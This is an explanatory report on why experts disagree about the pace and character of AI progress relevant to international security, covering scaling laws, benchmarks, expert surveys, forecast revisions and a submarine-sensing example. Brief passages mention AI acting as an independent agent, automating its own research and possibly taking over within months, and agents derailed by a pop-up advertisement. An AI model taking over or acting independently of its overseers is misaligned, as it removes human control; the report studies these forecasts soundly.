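# Why experts disagree about the pace and character of AI advances that matter for international security

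## What are experts trying to predict, and why do states care?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or planning. Today's leading systems are general-purpose. A single model can hold a conversation, write code and work through a mathematics problem, whereas older systems each did one job. Specialists disagree about how much more these systems will be able to do, how soon, and whether the change will come smoothly or in jumps. Governments care because some of these abilities, such as finding flaws in an adversary's software or speeding up weapons research, directly affect the military balance between states, and because armed forces plan their ships and missiles decades ahead.

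### How present systems are made

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The network learns from examples rather than from rules written for the task, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the main steps. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, imagery and sound; a language model learns chiefly by predicting what comes next in a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial, error and reward. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer or,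 in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Models have improved most in fields where such checks are possible.

Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason before they answer. These models write out intermediate steps and compare alternatives, and they tend to do better on hard problems the longer they work. A finished model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much computing its user will pay for, so its limits are hard to establish by testing.

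"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model. "Scaling" means giving a model more compute and data without changing the basic method. Each tenfold increase in training compute has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this pattern has held while models grew a millionfold in size. Such patterns, called scaling laws, describe technical measures of performance, and usefulness can lag behind those measures. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

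Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks can quickly become too easy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the best models' scores on one widely used set of examination questions rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts reach. (Language models drafted most of that review, for the RAND Corporation, and human researchers checked it.) Once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. A high score can also overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data. Even when they weren't, the score may reveal little about how well the model handles messier work. In evidence from before December 2025, a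 pop-up advertisement could derail some systems carrying out a task on a website.

### Pace and character

Forecasts of the pace of AI progress try to predict when AI will be able to do particular things and how fast it will improve. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has drawn up four scenarios for 2030, all of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents as plausible. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did. It might also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did after 2000 when new methods arrived. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 quickly does tasks that take people hours but still needs close supervision, whereas in the one where it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work in general.

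The character of an AI advance is the form the improvement takes. Two forecasters may both expect some military capability in 2035 but disagree about whether it will develop gradually or appear abruptly. A defence ministry can expect to see weaker versions for years beforehand if the capability develops gradually, but it may get no warning if the capability appears abruptly.

Whether AI has already shown abrupt jumps depends partly on how researchers measure performance. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and researchers call such jumps emergent. But Sarma and colleagues point to research in which many apparent jumps disappeared under a finer measure. Scoring each long sum as right or wrong makes a model seem to learn addition suddenly, while counting the correct digits makes its improvement look steady. The finer measure is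 better for forecasting, but the cruder one may be closer to what matters for security, since an attack on a computer network generally has to work from start to finish.

Improvement can also be uneven, leaving AI very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. Sources call such AI "jagged" or "spiky". One scoring scheme that Sarma and colleagues describe divides human intelligence into ten domains and tests models on each. Under that scheme, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, reached 57 percent of the level of a well-educated adult, and current systems had serious deficits in basic functions such as long-term memory. Such an average is a poor guide to danger, because a system that excels at hacking and fails at most other things could still do a state great harm.

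### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Some writers also require that the system set its own goals. Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter terms. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two seem to describe nearly the same world, yet respondents expect them decades apart. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

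Forecasters also need to specify which stage of an advance they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people use it in products and ordinary work. Later, it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

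The time between stages has ranged from months to decades. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use, but ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release.

Military and intelligence uses of AI may have large effects before they spread widely. A new industrial technique has to spread through many firms before it shows up in national output, but a single intelligence agency that could break a rival's encryption would benefit at once and have strong reason to keep the method secret. The balance of power could shift while outside observers still thought the capability did not exist.

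### Why the answer matters to states

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND explained to a United States Senate subcommittee why governments worry about AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) argued that AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber strike that disables an enemy's defences. It might also shift military balances more broadly as armed forces adopt it, guide amateurs through making dangerous weapons, or act in the world as an independent agent. The race to build AGI might itself cause instability.

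These dangers depend on different forecasts. The wonder weapon requires an abrupt advance that one side reaches well before the other, while the broader shift in power depends on how quickly armed forces can adopt new tools. AI could coach amateurs to make weapons if it were strong in just a few branches of biology or chemistry, perhaps while still far short of AGI. A race could start simply because leaders believe that AGI is near.

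Alex Weisiger, a political scientist who studies war, doubts that the first state to have AGI would gain as much as Mitre's first case suggests. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that competent adversaries avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. Every innovation also provokes counter-measures, as drones have in Ukraine. He takes no position on when AGI might arrive, and his doubts about how much power its capabilities would bring would stand even if the shortest technical forecasts proved correct.

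### The OpenAI paper

In February 2026, four OpenAI staff members tried to identify the technical uncertainties that matter most for relations between states (Pruet, Makanju et al., *AI and International Security*). They drew on interviews with people such as Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's joint AI centre. Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers". No interviewee expressed confidence in predicting the outcome. Danzig thought the effect on armed forces would depend mainly on whether they could assimilate the technology, and compared a military that cannot to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

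The paper does not forecast dates for important AI breakthroughs. It argues that reasonable experts can disagree about when they will come, "or even if they are possible at all on the current path". It contrasts AI with lasers and hypersonic missiles, whose future is uncertain within limits that planners can work with. Credible views on AI range from little change to the collapse of assumptions on which deterrence rests.

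Pruet and colleagues consider whether AI progress will be gradual, abrupt or, in between, "spiky". They define the first two by how capability responds to added resources, not by how it changes over time, so a capability that rises smoothly with compute could still leap within a year if a company multiplied its compute that year. They also show how smooth progress might have abrupt effects. Military planning contains traps, which are moves that look attractive until a planner traces their consequences far enough ahead. If a trap becomes visible only at the tenth step, a planner who improves from looking six steps ahead to nine will still miss it, but will see it after improving to ten. A side that can see that far may set traps its opponent cannot avoid.

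The paper's authors work for OpenAI, which benefits if governments regard its products as strategically important and its staff as indispensable advisers. The paper does conclude that AI laboratories must supply much of the missing knowledge. The interviewees come from American institutions, and one is OpenAI's chief economist. But the lead author, Pruet, had raised the same worry before he joined OpenAI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argued in November 2025 that AI threatens the assumptions beneath American defence plans, and Pruet, a physicist, was then listed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. His co-author Josh Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", expects AI to transform the world "over just a few years" (*Introducing Our Chief Futurist*), a far more definite view than the paper takes.

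In places, the paper too is more confident than its own account of expert opinion allows. It concludes from recent history that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, will solve any problem where success is measurable, given enough compute and data. Many critics of present methods would dispute that. The paper also suggests that the debate over timing is now largely between two years and ten, both short for security institutions, but surveys of researchers still produce dates in the 2040s and later.

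### The submarine example

Submarines that carry ballistic missiles deter attack because an enemy cannot find and destroy them before they fire back. The United States Navy plans to build twelve new ones, the Columbia class. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that each boat is designed to last 42 years and that the first is due in March 2029 under the Navy's latest budget. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Report to Congress on Navy’s Columbia-class Submarine Program 2 October 2025* (2025), the Navy intends to order the last boat in 2035. The first two boats need six to eight years from order to delivery. If the last takes about as long, it might arrive around 2042 and retire around 2084.

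Pruet and colleagues ask what happens if, from 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a hundred years of progress at the old rate, taking the technology to where planners would have expected it in 2130. That is roughly fifty years beyond anything the last submarine, which has not yet gone to sea, was meant to face.

The same arithmetic gives the year in which sensing reaches the level once expected for 2084. If progress speeds up by a factor of *k* starting in 2030, that year is 2030 + 54/*k*. A tenfold speed-up makes it 2035, when the Navy plans to order the boat. A doubling makes it 2057, when the boat would be about fifteen years old. If the tenfold speed-up starts in 2040 instead, the year is 2044, still near the start of the boat's life. So for a planner with a 42-year asset, whether progress accelerates, and by how much, can matter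 more than whether the acceleration starts a decade earlier or later.

The factor of ten is an assumption. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal with the same ratio, compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, whereas the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by improving the predictions of wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues quote both and concede that nobody has a sound way to project how AI will affect the pace of science. Their concrete evidence is modest. Researchers are using AI to separate a hull's faint magnetic trace from background noise, and to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors practical at sea. No breakthrough has been confirmed. Even if discovery sped up, sensors would still have to be laid across an ocean, and submarine designers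 could use AI too.

Still, the example bears on an assumption behind many reassuring arguments, that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. Weisiger expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the core interests of the states that have them as long as this is true. Better undersea sensing would undermine that assumption by making weapons at sea easier to find.

### Four disputes behind the spread

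A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. Sarma and colleagues group the cruxes under capability, "takeoff" and diffusion. Their capability crux contains two disputes worth separating.

Experts are trying to predict whether current trends in AI training will continue. Compute, data and the efficiency of training methods have all grown exponentially, and those who expect this to continue see no principled reason why scaling should fail at any particular size. Others point out that next-generation training runs are projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion each, and that models may use up the stock of good human text between 2026 and 2032.

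Experts who expect current trends to continue can still disagree about whether present methods will close the remaining gaps in AI capabilities. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, and that more compute will not fix either problem. His opponents answer that one method has already produced competence in medicine, mathematics and programming, and that the remaining gaps may close in the same way. Both sides expect scores on familiar tests to improve, so higher scores cannot settle the dispute. Performance on tasks unlike anything in the training data would be better evidence.

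The pace and character of AI advances both depend partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. If AI systems can do most AI research, each generation might speed up work on the next, so that years of progress happen in months, perhaps inside a laboratory and out of public view. Other experts expect a more gradual change, in which AI helps research slightly, then moderately, then greatly, with visible effects at each step. Some researchers expect neither, because large experiments take time to run no matter how quickly AI can propose them.

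Finally, experts disagree about how quickly AI capability translates into national power. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and great-power competition whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that in past technological revolutions the advantage went to the countries that spread an invention through their economies, which were not always the ones that pioneered it. Those who expect rapid change reply that sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself, which no earlier technology could do.

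## How far apart are the estimates, and how much of the gap is wording?

Forecasts that specialists published in 2026 for some form of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098. The 2027 date is for software that could replace the researchers at an AI company, while the 2098 date is for machines that could carry out every human occupation, including manual ones, so a person could consistently believe both. Such differences in definition explain part of the gap, but specialists who answer the same question can still disagree by decades.

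### Who has given dates

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about danger. The team also compared those who replied with those who did not. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner, so a fuller response might have brought the forecast date forward a little. Grace is defending her own survey, but she also calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

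In 2023 the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence, the survey's main milestone, a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption. According to *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, 1,714 people answered this question and their answers varied widely. AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves. A 50 percent chance by 2047 could therefore come from many people who are all unsure, or from two confident camps, one expecting 2030 and the other 2080. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Of his changes, he was most confident about showing the range of responses beside the combined figure.

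AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The combined forecast was now a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business press article. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10 percent), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds participants. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

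The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller, more recent poll of 103 researchers who had written AI papers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026 and reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22 percent of respondents thought that AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years, 19 percent expected it in three to five years, and 4 percent thought it impossible. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the answers show how widely researchers can disagree after reading the same definition.

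The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

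Metaculus is a website where anyone can post and update forecasts. As of July 2026, about 1,800 people there had forecast when "weakly general AI" would arrive, and their combined estimate was August 2028. About 1,900 had forecast the first general AI system, a harder milestone, and their combined estimate was October 2032. These forecasters chose whether to take part, so there is no response rate, and the site's users may differ from AI researchers.

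The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group forecasts a series of milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

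The research paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) gives a more cautious date for a related milestone. It reports that "tentative extrapolations" of recent trends put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028.

Company leaders also tend to give early dates. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues noted that some heads of leading laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as the only official forecast by an AI company, and its author is sceptical of it. Companies that raise money on the promise of such systems have an obvious interest in early dates,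 though their staff also see unreleased models before anyone else does.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. People in the industry took this as a long estimate, but a decade from 2025 is 2035, seven years earlier than the researchers' latest date for high-level machine intelligence. Whether an estimate counts as long therefore depends on which other estimates it is compared with.

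Governments have used dates from across this range. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed some 300 publications and judged 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AGI, "or potentially earlier". It also quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who said in 2025 that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, without defining human reasoning.

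The table lists the estimates in the order in which people gave them.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | No major disruption of science |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | No major disruption of science |
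| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2042 | Nearly the same questions as in 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2098 | Nearly the same questions as in 2023 |
| Anthropic, March 2025, in Redwood Research | "Powerful AI", at Nobel level in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | An expectation without a probability |
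| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | One person's judgement |
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030–2040, or earlier | A plausible window, not a median |
| Some laboratory heads, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI | Within one to four years | Definitions vary |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 | The year assumes arrival before 2100 |
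| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median year 2047 | The year assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Weakly general AI; first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 | Metaculus's own tests for each |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | From his version of the group's model |
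| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, September 2026 | Automation of months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026, in Playtech | AGI | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years, 4% never | Shares of respondents, not probabilities |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
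| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Part of the same forecast |

### How wording moves the dates

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and others when they would be able to do every occupation ("full automation of labour"). An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The second date should therefore be about the same as the first or earlier. But respondents forecast 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be the result of more cautious people choosing one of them.

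Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation requires deployment across the economy as well as capability. But respondents were estimating when occupations would become *automatable*, which is also a matter of capability. For high-level machine intelligence, at least, the instructions reproduced in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explicitly told respondents to set aside work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Perhaps many respondents thought of adoption anyway when they pictured whole occupations disappearing. It may also be easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" in the abstract than replacing a nurse or a judge. The researchers who ran the 2024 survey found a gap of 56 years and, Portfolio reports, did not know why it was so large.

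Adamczewski suggests, with only moderate confidence, combining the answers to the two questions. The date researchers gave in 2023 for human-level machines would then fall somewhere between 2047 and 2116. Anyone who quotes 2047 alone is leaving out the question that produced the later date.

The format of a question has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and asked others for its probability by a given year. Someone with a settled view that there is an even chance by 2045 would answer "50 percent" when asked about 2045. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the estimate for a single milestone by ten to fifteen years. Respondents seem to form much of their forecast while answering, when the format of the question can influence it.

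Changes in the estimates over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical. The date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 or 2060 in 2022 (accounts differ), 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, so a change in who answered might explain part of that year's large shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence. The further five-year shift in 2024 came from authors at the same six venues.

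Readers can also mistake a forecaster's most likely year for the median. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to its authors' most likely year rather than their median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to 2027, 12 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029, 8 percent to 2030 and 6 percent to 2031, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total first passes 50 percent. One author made this distinction in an online exchange, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, where he said that 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year for most of the group. Another participant replied that the way scenarios are written adds a further bias, because a writer who keeps asking what is most likely to happen next will choose the most likely duration for each step. Delays can be very long, while lucky breaks can save only so much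 time, so a scenario built this way tends to finish too early.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the members would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid. Readers objected, and the institute changed the text in November 2025, according to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's 2026 estimate for AGI is also a forecast of what most panel members will agree on, and they might not agree until some time after the first such system exists.

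### Turning a conditional date into a plain one

Newspapers could easily report the panel's 2050 as the year in which experts expect AGI. But it is the median year *on the assumption that* AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that assumption only 80 percent. The chance of AGI by 2050 is the chance that it arrives this century at all, multiplied by the chance that, if so, it comes in the first half of the expected range:

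P(by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So there is roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 60 percent chance of a later date or none. The overall chance reaches 50 percent in the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5 percent. The published medians don't give that year, but it would be about 2062 if the half of the conditional probability that lies after 2050 were spread evenly up to 2100. It would be a little earlier if, as seems likely, more of that probability falls soon after 2050.

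Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximation, because the median for each question may come from a different person. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 50, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance of its coming by 2050, if it comes this century, at 40, 50 and 90 percent in some order. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. If the experts' second answers are 40, 90 and 50 percent, respectively, their own chances for 2050 are 20, 72 and 47.5 percent, with a median of 47.5. If their second answers are instead 50, 40 and 90 percent, the median is 32 percent. To find the panel's true median, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median of the results.

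The correction matters less for a state that plans decades ahead. Assuming the same even spread, the median expert's forecast implies about a 67 percent chance of AGI by 2084, when the last Columbia-class submarine might retire. So even on a slow forecast, AGI would probably arrive while the Navy was still operating the boat.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with a new one, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that full automation of coding now came three to five years later than before. This was in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese editor's account of the change, gave the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated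 coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds.

Then the dates began to move earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier, though they had found new evidence and felt somewhat more confident. By then Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, while Lifland's median for that milestone was about 2030.

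By 10 November, all of the update's authors expected it in 2027. Their main reason was a report in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

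They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue) in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending the growth in staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, but people may overrate the help they get. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles pointed to late 2027. The group also reran its full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027. That date moved later when they also required the multiplier to be about 1.2 in May, because this implied slower growth.

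The close agreement among these results is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same company's account of its own work and others start from METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have required much less revision. The simulated histories that gave February 2027 also come from a part of the model that its builders had thought very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency, may have made modelling errors, and have not reached firm conclusions about why the old model failed. They think any errors are very unlikely to overturn the main result.

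Others gave early dates in the same weeks. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress and said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post reported by Common Dreams. He was apparently reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic's unverified claim to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, rather than to METR's report. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the defence publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

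Some people who follow these forecasts closely agreed with the direction of the revision but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. They also thought the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. Others rejected the premise, including Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, who wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and saw the danger in the people who control the technology. The latest published answers from the large groups of experts predate METR's findings. AI Impacts' are from December 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute's are from the spring of 2026, so their later forecast dates don't show that those experts considered the findings and kept their forecasts unchanged.

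### Disagreement over the same milestone

Wording doesn't explain the whole gap, because forecasters with a stricter definition sometimes give earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's milestone is at least as hard, since it requires AI to beat the top experts at virtually everything. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the AI Futures milestone a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, whereas the median expert's answers imply about a 40 percent chance of the panel's milestone by 2050. The forecasts were made months apart, which accounts for some of the difference, and a delay before the panel agreed that AGI had arrived might account for some too, but neither plausibly accounts for two decades.

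Wording explains more of the gap with the AI Impacts survey. Its respondents gave only a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, but that milestone includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A forecaster could see a 50 percent chance of AI that surpasses every expert at desk work by the end of 2027 and still agree with the respondents about machines that must also do physical work, and do it all more cheaply than people.

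People working on the same project can also disagree. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) helped write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, so it used the same definition of a superhuman coder as its co-authors, but it expected the milestone to take about three times as long to reach. Sarma and colleagues find more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

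The disagreement is just as wide over a milestone that seems to leave little room for interpretation. The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar reward for a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. People could argue over whether a proof by a mathematician working with Claude counts as AI solving the problem, but that ambiguity is far too small to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

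People who agree about what AGI requires may still disagree about when it will come. In the Cybernews poll, 52 percent of respondents thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 percent thought that it already existed or would within five years. These shares total 118 percent, so at least 18 percent of respondents must have given both answers. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, while others who think one is needed expect to wait much longer.

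## Can past trends in AI be extended into the future?

Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon mostly extend past trends, which have been fairly regular. Researchers track how a model's errors fall as developers use more compute, how the best models score across dozens of benchmarks, and the length of the tasks AI can complete. If the trend in task length continues, sometime between late 2027 and early 2031 AI will be able to complete a programming task that would take a person a working year. The date depends on which past models the forecaster includes and how often the AI has to succeed. But no trend shows how much capability AI would need to replace researchers or upset a military balance, and the tasks used in the measurements are tidier than most real work.

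Pruet and colleagues warn that past trends in AI are "often not reliable predictors". Sarma and colleagues think some of these trends do have predictive value, because hardware economics drives the growth of compute, investors have their own money at stake, and scaling laws have held so far.

### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average, over many words, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The scaling law for training relates the loss *L* to the training compute *C*:

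L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

Here L∞ is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from smaller training runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI left out the L∞ term and found that *b* was about 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11 percent cut. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to keep multiplying, as it has since 2010. Pruet and colleagues note that today's largest models used more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest of that year.

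The formula assumes a fixed training method, but methods improve too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of around six each year. The formula also predicts only loss, so forecasters who care about abilities such as finding flaws in software have to measure them directly.

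### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. To get around this, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, nearly 40 when it published *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The method gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *k* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

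score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_k × (C_m − D_k)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The points have no meaning outside this scale, so a score of 160 does not mean that a model is 7 percent more capable than GPT-5.

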